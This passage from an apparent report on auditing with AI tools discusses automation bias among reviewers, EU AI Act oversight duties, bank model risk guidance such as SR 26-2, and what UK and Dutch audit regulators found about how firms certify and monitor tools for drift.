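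These errors were unusually easy to verify because a library catalogue shows whether a book exists. A reviewer could have found them by checking the finished output, without redoing the research. A misread lease clause or a wrongly low risk score would be much harder to detect, and an outside academic could not notice it because audit working papers are not public.

### What could make reviewers better?

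The right remedy depends on why the reviewer missed the error. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. More time, or a link to the relevant clause, may help an auditor who didn't look, but it will do little for one who read the clause and decided that the tool must be right.

Forming a view before seeing the output addresses both problems. An auditor who has already written down which contracts contain leases has had to read them, and has their own answer to defend. Vicente and Matute's third experiment offers indirect support, since people working alone were right on 96% of the samples that misled the others. The experiment did not test whether they would have changed a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Forming a view first takes time, so a firm might require it only for a random sample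 of contracts and for the judgements that matter most.

A cheaper control is to prompt users to reflect. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which show users questions to keep them thinking critically, and "defeaters", which warn that an output may be unreliable and require users to consult other evidence. Before accepting a lease, for example, an auditor might have to identify the clause that gives the client control of the warehouse. A defeater might appear when a contract is in a language in which the firm never tested the tool. Neither proposal comes with test results, and their proponents limit them to tasks without severe time pressure. Auditors may learn to click through the prompts in the last week of an audit.

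Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the flight task on automation bias, later found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for a different part of the job did not help. An audit firm that holds reviewers to their time budget more strictly than to their accuracy may therefore gain little from making them sign off their work.

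A firm can also estimate s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by hiding test errors among the outputs they check. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 false summaries, the firm can estimate s at 50% and increase the sample from 59 to 119. The estimate is rough, because 10 out of 20 is consistent with true rates from about 27%, which would require a sample of roughly 220, to about 73%, which would require roughly 80. The firm must also remove every test error before the team relies on the output.

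Planting test errors may also keep auditors alert. In the earlier example of ten-minute checks, an auditor encountered an error about once every 33 hours. If the firm planted enough test errors to make one output in 20 wrong, the auditor would encounter one about every three hours and 20 minutes. This benefit is plausible but unproven for auditors, and reviewers might resent the tests or start looking only for the kinds of error that the firm tends to plant.

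General training and warnings seem weaker on their own. Deloitte's team had been trained, and the warned participants in the third tissue experiment did hardly any better than the others. Training might work better if it covers a specific tool's known failures, as the FRC suggests. Unlike a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", knowing that a tool tends to miss leases in logistics contracts helps an auditor decide which contracts to read.

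### Does the EU AI Act require anything more?

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable these overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on the output. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

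These duties will rarely apply to audit tools. They cover only high-risk systems, which are products covered by EU safety law, safety components of those products, or systems for listed uses such as education, credit scoring and public services. Auditing financial statements is not a listed use. Article 14 may therefore cover a bank's model for scoring loan applicants but not the tool its auditor uses to test the loans. An audit firm could still be subject to the rules for other software, such as a system that screens job applicants.

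The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is an adequate safeguard. A provider might satisfy the Act's wording on awareness with a notice in the instructions, although the Act also requires oversight to be effective. The provider controls the system's design, but the deployer controls the workload, deadlines and training that also affect automation bias, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention it. An audit firm that builds its own tools controls both the design and the working conditions, so it has less excuse for not addressing the bias itself.

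Breaches would also be hard to prove. One wrong decision does not show that a reviewer was biased, since careful people make mistakes too, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the review, such as by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. An audit firm could do the same with its own records. If a reviewer approved 60 contract summaries in ten minutes, the file may show that a review took place, but it is little evidence that anyone read the contracts.

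A law that targeted only automation bias could also make people trust AI too little. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could comply by making its system express doubt about its outputs, which might lead users to reject correct ones. They want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion. They think the best safeguard could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect legislators to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

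## What does model risk management require, and does it fit an audit firm?

Planted errors and second reviews help only if someone in the firm is responsible for running them and has the power to act on the results. Since 2011, US banks have organised this work as model risk management, the practice of listing, validating, monitoring and challenging the models a business relies on. Much of it would suit an audit firm's scoring model, but the current US guidance leaves out tools built on language models and relies on outcome data that auditors seldom have.

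### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out model risk management in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were using more models, partly because of new rules on how much capital they must hold, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also points to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how much losses would coincide. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017.

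The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April 2026. It keeps the main ideas, including the three parts of validation and the principle that qualified people should challenge each model. It drops most of the detailed instructions, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains.

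| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on their pay | Enough independence to stay objective |
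| Board of directors | Approves the policies and reviews them yearly | No specific duties |
| Supplier models | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation and contingency plans | Validation and monitoring, with no explicit call for contingency plans |

The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

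### Which audit tools count as models?

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. An isolation forest that scores journal entries fits this definition well, and the agencies confirm that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

The definition does not cover a tool that lists every entry posted at a weekend, because it excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies had already indicated, in a 2021 statement on money laundering, that simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor were not models.

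The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, so it does not cover an assistant that summarises leases or an agent that prepares working papers. But an agent may still call a scoring model that the guidance does cover. If the agent leaves out December's entries, the model could score the other eleven months correctly and pass every test. Someone validating only the model would have no reason to notice that December was missing.

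#### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The reason given in the footnote is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a second reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. Until there is one, banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management.

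The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. The critical article in American Banker agrees that SR 11-7 suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It adds that a faulty decision can spread when agents work in a chain, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another American Banker opinion piece, defends the exclusion, arguing that nobody can fully validate a tool before use if its supplier keeps updating it.

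That is a good argument against relying on one validation before launch, but a weaker one against the rest of the framework, because a tool that keeps changing needs an owner, a version record and repeated tests more than a stable one does. A firm can rerun the tool on its 300 solved lease contracts after every update without knowing how the supplier built the model.

#### Guidance since April

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave bank examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The OCC now calls AI, including ordinary AI tools, "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

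The OCC says some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, as long as banks adapt them to how fast a tool changes, how much its answers vary and how far it depends on a supplier. Before launch and after any material change, a bank may document what a system is and isn't allowed to do. It may monitor average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. For a lease tool, that might mean tracking the logistics contracts separately.

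The OCC (2026) also suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This approach suits an audit firm better than the definition in SR 26-2, under which a fixed rule needs no attention even if the audit depends heavily on it.

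In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A limited search found no sign that they had done so by early December. Meanwhile, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks, among other things, whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state bank supervisors have published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners.

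### One scoring model, step by step

Suppose an audit firm uses an isolation forest to choose which journal entries to examine on 400 audits a year, and decides to manage this model as a large bank would.

#### The inventory record

The firm first enters the model in its inventory, a list of all the models it uses or is developing. The agencies leave the contents to each bank, provided that the record is enough to understand the risks. A useful one might look like this:

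| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Model | Isolation forest, version 3, trained on ledgers for 2024 |
| Owner | A named partner in the audit technology team |
| Permitted use | Choosing journal entries to examine, at companies that use accounting system A or B |
| Forbidden use | Concluding that entries with low scores are correct |
| Known weaknesses | Frauds repeated every month; payments matched to the wrong invoice |
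| Risk rating | High |
| Next test | November |

The owner is a person because a committee can easily put off dealing with a failing test until its next meeting. The permitted use is specific because even an accurate model becomes risky when people apply it to something else. If a team wants to use this model at an insurer with a different accounting system, the owner has to consider whether the old tests still apply.

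#### The risk rating

The agencies assess a model's risk from its inherent risk and its materiality, terms that have different meanings in auditing. Here, inherent risk comes from features of the model such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The isolation forest's inherent risk is fairly high because it assumes that problematic entries look unusual, which is often false, and because it depends on data from hundreds of clients' systems.

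Materiality here combines the model's exposure, meaning how much the business depends on its output, with its purpose. It does not refer to the size of a misstatement. A bank might measure exposure by the value of the loans a model covers. An audit firm could count the audits that use the model, but it should also consider what other work the model has replaced. A model failure matters less if auditors still apply fixed rules and choose some entries themselves than if they examine only the entries the model lists.

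The firm rates the model's risk as high because of its purpose. Auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries for fraud, and the agencies generally consider models riskier when they help meet regulatory requirements. A model that predicts how many hours an audit will take could get a low rating, since a bad prediction mostly inconveniences the people who plan the work. The firm might only list that model and watch how people use it. The rating would have to rise if partners started treating a low prediction as a sign that a client was low-risk.

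#### Validation before use

Validation begins with conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense for the task. The validators ask why they should expect an unusual entry to be a problem, and which problems would look ordinary. They find that the model processes one entry at a time, so it cannot detect a payment matched to the wrong invoice. This review requires someone who understands both the algorithm and the fraud, but it can be done without test data.

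Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. The audit firm has no loan defaults to count, so it plants 30 errors in copies of 20 clients' ledgers. This is an out-of-time test because the ledgers are for 2025, a year later than the training data.

| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught by the model | Caught with an added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual amount | 120 | 114 | 114 |
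| Rare pair of accounts | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Unusual user | 120 | 102 | 102 |
| Unusual posting time | 120 | 96 | 96 |
| Contra account never used before | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 600 | 480 (80%) | 540 (90%) |

The model misses half the errors of the last type, although the total looks acceptable. The validators approve it on condition that the firm adds a fixed rule listing every entry with a new contra account. The rule catches the other 60 errors but adds false alarms when companies open accounts for good reasons.

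One planted error in ten is now caught only by the rule. A firm that copied SR 26-2 word for word would not have to list or test the rule, because a fixed rule is not a model. If someone later changed the account codes and the rule stopped working, recall would drop from 90% to 80% without any change in the model's own results. The firm should therefore include the rule in its inventory too.

#### Alert thresholds

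Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when clients, data or conditions change. SR 26-2 leaves the thresholds and timing to the bank. The audit firm plants 600 fresh errors every November and investigates if the model catches fewer than 460. If nothing has changed, the chance of a result that low is less than 2%. If the model catches fewer than 420, the firm suspends it everywhere. Each client and each type of error also has its own threshold.

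The next November, the model catches 426. Five of the 20 test clients have moved to a new version of system A, and the breakdown shows where the problem is:

| | Planted | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 clients on the old systems | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| 5 clients on the new version | 150 | 66 | 44% |
| Total | 600 | 426 | 71% |

#### The challenger

The model's owner proposes to retrain it in the spring and keep using it until then, because most of the firm's audits are about to start. Effective challenge is meant for decisions like this. The agencies describe it as critical analysis by experts who know enough to question the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get it changed.

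Each of these is harder to arrange in an audit firm than it sounds. The expertise probably has to come from two people, because a data scientist may not know how someone would disguise a payment, and an experienced fraud auditor may not understand the algorithm. SR 11-7 suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their validations and how critical their reviews were. SR 26-2 doesn't include this suggestion, but an audit firm would be wise to keep it. In a partnership, the people with enough standing to stop a tool from being used usually share in the profits it helps to earn.

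In this example, the challenger asks the owner to defend the 44%, and the owner can't. If the challenger could only write a memo, the model might stay in use until spring, but a challenger with enough influence can insist that the firm restrict it now.

#### Restricting or retiring the model

The firm bars the model from audits of companies on the new version. Auditors of those companies use fixed rules and choose further entries themselves, while other teams keep using the model. The technology team retrains the model on ledgers from the new version, and the validators test it with errors it has not seen. If recall on those ledgers returns to about 80%, the firm lifts the restriction. If repeated attempts fail, the firm retires the model for those companies but keeps its record, because an inspector may later ask about an audit that relied on it.

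A bank that finds a fault in a loan model can correct its future decisions and adjust its reserves. An audit firm also has to consider the opinions it has already signed. Suppose 100 of its 400 clients now use the new version and most have a December year-end. If the firm finds the fault in November, it can still change nearly all of those audits, but if it finds the fault in June, it may have to reconsider up to 100 finished ones. For auditors, when they test matters at least as much as how often. The yearly review that SR 26-2 dropped suits them well if they do it before the busy season.

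Someone also has to check that these steps are carried out. In a bank, internal audit does this by evaluating whether model risk management is rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation. In an audit firm, the team that inspects the quality of finished audits could do the same. It might look for audits that kept using the model after the restriction, which no test of the model would reveal.

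### The UK and Canada cover more tools

British and Canadian supervisors define the scope more broadly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its principles since 17 May 2024. The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) says they cover all models that inform business decisions, whether built or bought and regardless of technology. Under that wording, a bank can't exclude a language model just because it is new. The principles are aimed at firms that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, according to an overview on JD Supra.

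*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), goes further. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks and insurers of every size, in proportion to their risk. It defines a model as the use of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, to process data into results. The assumptions can be "judgmental", so a list of fixed rules that reflects auditors' views of what looks suspicious might qualify. According to DWW, the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. Some institutions wanted a narrower definition, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad and lets institutions exempt models with negligible risk from most of the requirements.

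Under E-23, a fall in performance, or a material change in a model's data or use, is also a reason to review the model's risk rating. The rating determines how often the institution reviews and monitors the model and how senior its approver must be. In the example, the fall to 71% would trigger a rating review even if the firm expected to fix the problem quickly. SR 26-2 also tells banks to adjust or rebuild a model when its performance deteriorates, but it doesn't explicitly tie the deterioration to a new rating.

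The Canadian guideline would therefore be a better template for an audit firm. It could cover all three kinds of audit tool, and the firm would decide how much work each tool needs based on the damage it could cause.

### Does it fit an audit firm?

None of this applies directly to audit firms. The bank supervisors wrote for the institutions they oversee, and SR 26-2 does not discuss the tools of a bank's external auditor. An audit firm can adopt the practice voluntarily, but bank examiners will not check whether its challenger has any power.

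The lack of outcome data is the most serious obstacle to using model risk management in an audit firm. A bank whose model omits a reason why people default will still see the defaults, but an audit firm that omits a kind of fraud from its planted test cases gets no such correction. The challenger therefore matters more in an audit firm than in a bank, because the best question to ask about a good test result may be which errors the test left out.

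#### Global networks

The Big Four are networks of separate national firms. A central team may build a model that a Dutch or Australian firm uses, but the national firm signs the opinion and answers to its own regulator. E-23 separates the roles of owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user, and a network could give each role to a different firm without anyone knowing everything about how the model was built, approved and used.

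A network-wide total can hide a failure in one country, just as a firm-wide total can hide a failure at one client. Each national firm therefore needs its own test results and the right to switch the model off locally.

A shared model also means that one fault can affect thousands of audits at once. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider this aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on each other or on the same data and methods. For an audit network, the obvious example is a set of tools that seem separate but all use the same supplier's language model. One update to that model could weaken the lease tool, the board-minutes tool and the agent that checks them.

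#### Small firms and bought tools

Small firms may buy a tool whose code and training data they cannot inspect. Banking agencies acknowledge that suppliers may withhold this information, but still expect a bank to understand the product's design and performance and to monitor its results. They allow outside parties to validate the product.

A small firm can do part of what model risk management requires without the supplier's help. If it plants 30 errors in each of five clients' ledgers, a tool with 80% recall should catch about 120 of the 150. If the firm treats a catch of 109 or fewer as a warning, it would notice a fall in recall to 70% roughly four times in five, but a fall to 75% only about once in four. The firm probably lacks someone who can design realistic errors, but several small firms could hire the same validator and pool their counts.

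Small firms would still have little power over the supplier. A bank may be able to threaten to switch suppliers, but a firm with 15 auditors may have to accept an update the day it arrives. A contingency plan, which SR 26-2 no longer explicitly calls for, is therefore more important to a small firm than to a bank. It could be as simple as a set of fixed rules that the auditors already know how to run.

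#### The auditor is missing from the model's record

Model risk management mostly measures the tool's performance. If auditors come to trust the tool and catch fewer of the problems it misses, the test results in the model's record will not change.

The agencies recognise that a sound model can be dangerous when misused, and they advise users to learn its limitations and supplement its output with other analysis. This advice doesn't include a test of whether users follow it. The OCC's November framework gives human oversight more attention, distinguishing approval before an output takes effect from monitoring by someone who can intervene. An audit firm could also plant hidden errors to test its reviewers, then add their results to the inventory record with a separate alert threshold.

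#### Does it reduce errors?

SR 26-2 includes no data on whether these practices prevent mistakes. The agencies base it on their experience as supervisors, feedback from banks and advances in modelling, and they concede that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. Weak control of models plausibly made the 2008 crisis worse, but that doesn't show that SR 11-7 provided the right controls, or that inventories and challengers did more good than the higher capital requirements introduced around the same time.

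The effect of model risk management would be hard to measure in banks, because those that do it best probably also have better data and staff. An audit firm could run a small trial, applying the full process to half its scoring models, chosen at random, and only the existing controls to the rest. After two years, a team that had worked on neither group could plant the same new errors in both and compare how many were missed. That would be a more direct test than counting completed forms, but with a few dozen models at most, the firm would detect only a large difference.

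## What do audit regulators expect, and what have they found in firms?

The binding rules for audit firms cover their tools, but in far less detail than the bank supervisors' guidance. Audit regulators have tried to supply the missing detail with reviews and advice that firms are mostly free to adapt.

### The binding standards

The main rule is ISQM 1, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) on how an audit firm manages the quality of its work. The UK has its own version. A firm must set quality objectives, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, and respond to those risks. The FRC explains that one objective is to obtain or develop appropriate technology, and to implement, maintain and use it appropriately. This objective covers fixed rules and isolation forests as well as language models, so its scope is wider than that of the US banking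 guidance.

The word "maintains" in ISQM 1 matters most for drift. A firm whose scoring model fell from 80% recall to 52% without anyone noticing would struggle to argue that it had maintained the model. But ISQM 1 sets no minimum recall and no interval between tests, so an inspector can criticise a firm for having no process, but can't say that the standard required a test by a particular date.

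ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner responsible for quality on an individual audit. Its explanatory material lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken professional scepticism. It describes this bias as a tendency to favour a system's output even when human reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on it. This description fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because an auditor who never looks at the unflagged entries has no contradictory information to ignore.

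QC 1000, which the PCAOB adopted in 2024, is the US equivalent of ISQM 1 and also covers a firm's whole system of quality control, including its technology. The PCAOB postponed the standard by a year. In June 2026 it proposed to rescind several provisions, including a requirement that the largest auditors of public companies employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board voted in September to ease the standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The standard still takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

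The provision for an outside expert matters most here. An expert from outside the partnership could have asked how the firm knows that its tools still work, much as a challenger does in a bank, and would have had no share in the profits those tools help earn. If the final text follows the June proposal, the largest US firms will have to create that independence themselves.

The PCAOB also amended its evidence standards in 2024 to address technology-assisted analysis. The amendments mainly cover the reliability of electronic data and how auditors follow up on items the analysis selects. They don't specify when a firm should retest the software.

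### How six UK firms certified their tools

The FRC's review of certification, published on 24 June 2025, covered the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC). FRC staff asked for information in April 2024, met each firm that summer, read policies and forms, and observed the process for a small sample of tools. They did not test whether any tool found misstatements. The answers are more than two and a half years old and date from when the firms had barely begun to use generative AI on audits, so some of the gaps may have closed.

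Most firms had well-established processes for certifying a tool before auditors could use it. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result or by reviewing its code. The FRC also found weaknesses:

- Some firms had no formal written policy behind parts of the process.
- At some firms, certain older tools had never gone through formal certification.
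- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in the certification form. The others said they explained these in training or guidance.
- Some forms for tools built by a single audit team were worded so that filling them in seemed optional.

Most firms also applied the same central process to every tool, whatever its risk, which can take testing time away from the riskier tools. A model that selects journal entries on 400 audits needs more testing than a program that reformats spreadsheets, and a firm with limited staff can't give both the most thorough test.

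Firms often piloted a tool before releasing it widely, and some said they might do so on lower-risk audits of companies that are not public interest entities (public interest entities include listed companies, banks and insurers). This limits the harm if the tool fails, but it may also make the tool look better than it is, because such companies may have simpler ledgers. If recall is 85% in the pilot and 70% at a multinational bank, later monitoring for change will not reveal the shortfall, because recall at the bank was 70% from the start.

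Several firms were using machine learning to find unusual journals or revenue transactions. Generative AI was still limited to chatbots and similar aids. The firms acknowledged that their existing certification might not cover risks specific to AI, such as unsuitable training data, and were planning to add to it. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using AI tools on live audits.

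### Firms counted users instead of errors

Once a tool was in use, firms mostly monitored how many audit teams used it, usually to manage software licences, and they did this only for the more popular tools. One firm reported usage against targets. None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality.

Usage figures can be misleading. If auditors come to trust a tool, they may use it more even as recall falls, and a firm with usage targets would count this as success. Low usage is also ambiguous, because auditors may be avoiding a bad tool or a good one they don't like.

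A firm can check whether a tool is getting worse by planting errors in copies of this year's ledgers and measuring its recall, the share of those errors it catches. The firm can't easily measure how much the tool improves audits, because most missed misstatements never come to light and the same audit includes many other procedures. That is a fair reason for having no figure for audit quality, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a recall figure.

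### Why recertification after a change misses drift

Most of the firms formally recertified a tool only when somebody changed or updated it. They usually relied on the tool's owner to notice that a change called for recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or issues, and whether the certification records were still up to date. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

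These arrangements suit ordinary software, such as a program that adds up invoices, which keeps working unless somebody changes it, but they don't protect a scoring model against data drift.

Suppose a firm certifies a scoring model in November 2025 and uses it on 400 clients. In spring 2026, 100 of those clients move to a new version of their accounting system, and the model's recall on their ledgers falls from 80% to 44%, as in the earlier example. Nobody has changed the model, so nothing triggers recertification. The model's owner confirms in good faith that there have been no changes and no reported issues. The three-year limit forces a new test by November 2028. By then the firm has used the weakened model on those 100 clients' accounts for 2026 and 2027, a total of 200 audits.

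Even the three-year test would help only if the firm used new ledgers, because the unchanged model would pass the 2025 cases again.

| What has changed | Recertify after a change to the tool | Owner's yearly confirmation | Recertify every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm updates the model | Detects a problem at once | Provides a backup if the update slipped through | Detects it late |
| A supplier updates it without notice | Misses it | Misses it unless users complain | Detects it late |
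| Clients change their accounting systems | Misses it | Misses it unless users complain | Detects it late, if the test uses new ledgers |
| Fraud takes a new form | Misses it | Almost certainly misses it | Detects it only if the test includes the new form |

The FRC welcomed the three-year limit as a way to check that more stable tools remain appropriate. Stable tools need such a limit because firms retest tools when they update them, so a tool that nobody updates is the most likely to go years without a test. But three years is a long time to leave a model untested when the ledgers it processes keep changing.

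Firms also test the general IT controls around their tools, typically every year. These controls govern things such as who can access or alter a program. They can show that nobody tampered with the model, but an unaltered model can still drift when the data changes.

Changes at clients would be a better trigger for retesting. Audit teams have to understand a client's systems anyway, so they usually know about a new accounting system or an acquisition within months. If they reported such changes to the tool's owner, the firm could retest the model on the affected ledgers before the busy season. The FRC's review does not describe any firm doing this.

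### Keeping a record of versions

On the same day as its review, the FRC published guidance on what firms should document about AI tools. It divides the records between the firm's central files and the file for each audit.

The firm would record centrally when it approved and retired each version, why it is confident that the tool works, and what training auditors receive, including ways to reduce automation bias. The audit file would record which version the team used, any settings it changed, the data or prompts it entered, and why the tool suited that client. If the software only lets auditors open the latest approved version, the firm may record that control centrally and leave the version number out of each file.

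Tools from outside suppliers are harder to track because some change continuously and have no version numbers. For these, the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures that the tool remains appropriate. This addresses drift more directly than the rules on version numbers do, because the firm cannot wait for an update to trigger a test. The guidance leaves the method to the firm, and regularly rerunning cases with known answers would be an obvious choice.

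Version records are most useful after a firm discovers a fault. If version 3 of a lease tool missed logistics contracts, the firm can list the audits that used version 3 and reconsider them. For data drift, the firm needs more than the version. In the example above, all 400 audits used the same version but only 100 were affected, so the firm would also need to know which accounting system each client had.

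The FRC describes the guidance as not prescriptive and still assesses firms only against the binding standards. It also warns that too much documentation can take time away from more useful work. For example, a team that checks every output against its cited source may need to record less about the tool.

### What the Dutch regulator found

The AFM published its study of audit tools in December 2025. It visited 13 firms, 11 of which are not licensed to audit public interest entities, so it covered much smaller firms than the FRC did. It examined each firm's quality control and how auditors had used tools in two audit files. It also spoke to the suppliers of eight tools and collected data from the six Dutch firms that audit public interest entities.

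The study defined tools broadly, from documentation software to generative AI, and most of its findings are not specific to AI. At the six larger firms, 12% of the tools planned for 2025 included AI. Nearly all firms used generative AI, for example to summarise minutes or answer questions about methodology.

The AFM found that firms did not systematically monitor how auditors used the tools or what effect the tools had. It warned that incorrect use and technical errors could therefore go unnoticed. On average, firms had actual data on how often auditors used 20% of their tools, only estimates for 74%, and no information for the other 6%.

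This agrees with the FRC's finding and is in one respect worse, since many firms had no reliable count of users. A firm that doesn't know which audits used a tool can't work out which ones to reopen when the tool fails. But both studies describe what firms do, and neither shows how many tools had become less accurate.

#### Monitoring accuracy

Three of the 12 "building blocks" in the AFM's advice deal most directly with drift and trust. One is the requirement, discussed earlier, that outputs be verifiable or replicable. Another covers monitoring, for which the AFM suggests collecting evidence from sources such as usage logs, incident reports, user surveys and expert reviews of finished audits. The AFM praises a firm whose dashboard lets a board member see which significant deviations a tool flagged and how the auditor dealt with them. Such a dashboard could show that one office dismisses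 nearly every flag, but it would not show that the tool has stopped flagging the right entries.

For generative AI, the AFM also suggests that firms define the correct answers to certain tasks in advance and test the tool on those tasks regularly, including after each model update. It also mentions tracking precision, recall and the F1 score. These methods test for drift and are more specific than anything the FRC reported finding at the six UK firms, but they still depend on fresh test cases for the reasons given earlier.

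#### The "halo effect"

Under the building block on responsibility, the external auditor is ultimately responsible for whatever the tool produces. The AFM considers over-reliance a greater risk with generative AI than with traditional tools because the output is well structured and seems human. It calls this a "halo effect", in which a convincing presentation leads the auditor to overlook fabrications or mistakes. This is the supervisors' judgement, and the study did not measure how often this effect occurred.

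The AFM also found that it wasn't always clear where auditors had used generative AI. This weakens review, because a manager who doesn't know that a model drafted a memo may assume that the junior auditor read all the contracts, and so may look for the errors people make instead of the ones models make.

One practice the AFM approves of is a workflow that stops until the auditor confirms that they have validated the output. The tool also displays reliability scores and a reminder of the risks of AI. The pause may help, but the AFM gives no evidence that it reduces errors. There is reason for doubt because, as described earlier, general warnings have had mixed results and relying on outdated confidence scores is dangerous.

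Some auditors assessed a client's fraud risks themselves and only then asked the AI tool what they might have missed. This practice looks more promising because, if the tool has become worse at suggesting risks, the auditor loses some help but still has the original assessment.

The AFM lets firms decide which building blocks they need, but they must still comply with the law. It plans to pay more attention to tools in its supervision, and Alkan reported that the AFM had made AI tools in audits a priority for 2026.

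### What the FRC added in 2026

The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI, published in March 2026, addresses several of the gaps it had found in 2025. It lists more reasons to recertify a tool:

- An update to a component or input materially changes the tool's performance.
- The firm wants to use the tool for a materially different task.
- Somebody observes a problem with its performance.
- Auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change.
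- A certain amount of time has passed.

The time limit and the observed problem are the most important triggers for data drift, because neither requires a change to the tool. A drifted model often produces no visible problem, so the time limit is the more dependable of the two, but the FRC does not suggest how many months it should be.

Under the guidance, certification also applies to a tool in a particular use. Certifying a language model to summarise board minutes, for example, does not certify it to find leases. This is stricter than approving a product once, and it would prevent some failures that look like drift but come from using a tool for work nobody tested it on.

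On version control, the FRC suggests that the firm monitor updates to every component, including those made by outside suppliers, and control whether and how the updates reach its audit tools. The firm can then test a new model on its 300 solved lease contracts before any auditor uses the model.

Under the new guidance, monitoring means tracking the quality and consistency of a tool's outputs, patterns of failure, unexpected behaviour and the effect on audit quality. The results can help the firm decide whether to retrain its staff, redesign the tool or stop using it. This is a big improvement on counting licences. But almost all of the guidance concerns what a firm "may" do, so a firm could monitor only usage without breaking any rule except, perhaps, the general duty in ISQM 1.

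#### How much error is acceptable?

In its guidance, the FRC accepts that tools will make mistakes. It says a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI procedure if the procedure reduces audit risk much more than the alternatives when it works, as long as the expected audit risk is still lower.

Suppose a traditional procedure misses 40% of material misstatements. An AI tool misses 15% when it works properly and 70% when it has drifted. If the chance that it has drifted is 10%, the expected share missed is:

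0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 70% = 20.5%

The tool is clearly better on average, and would remain so until the chance of drift reached about 45%. At that point, its expected share missed would be 40%, the same as the traditional procedure's.

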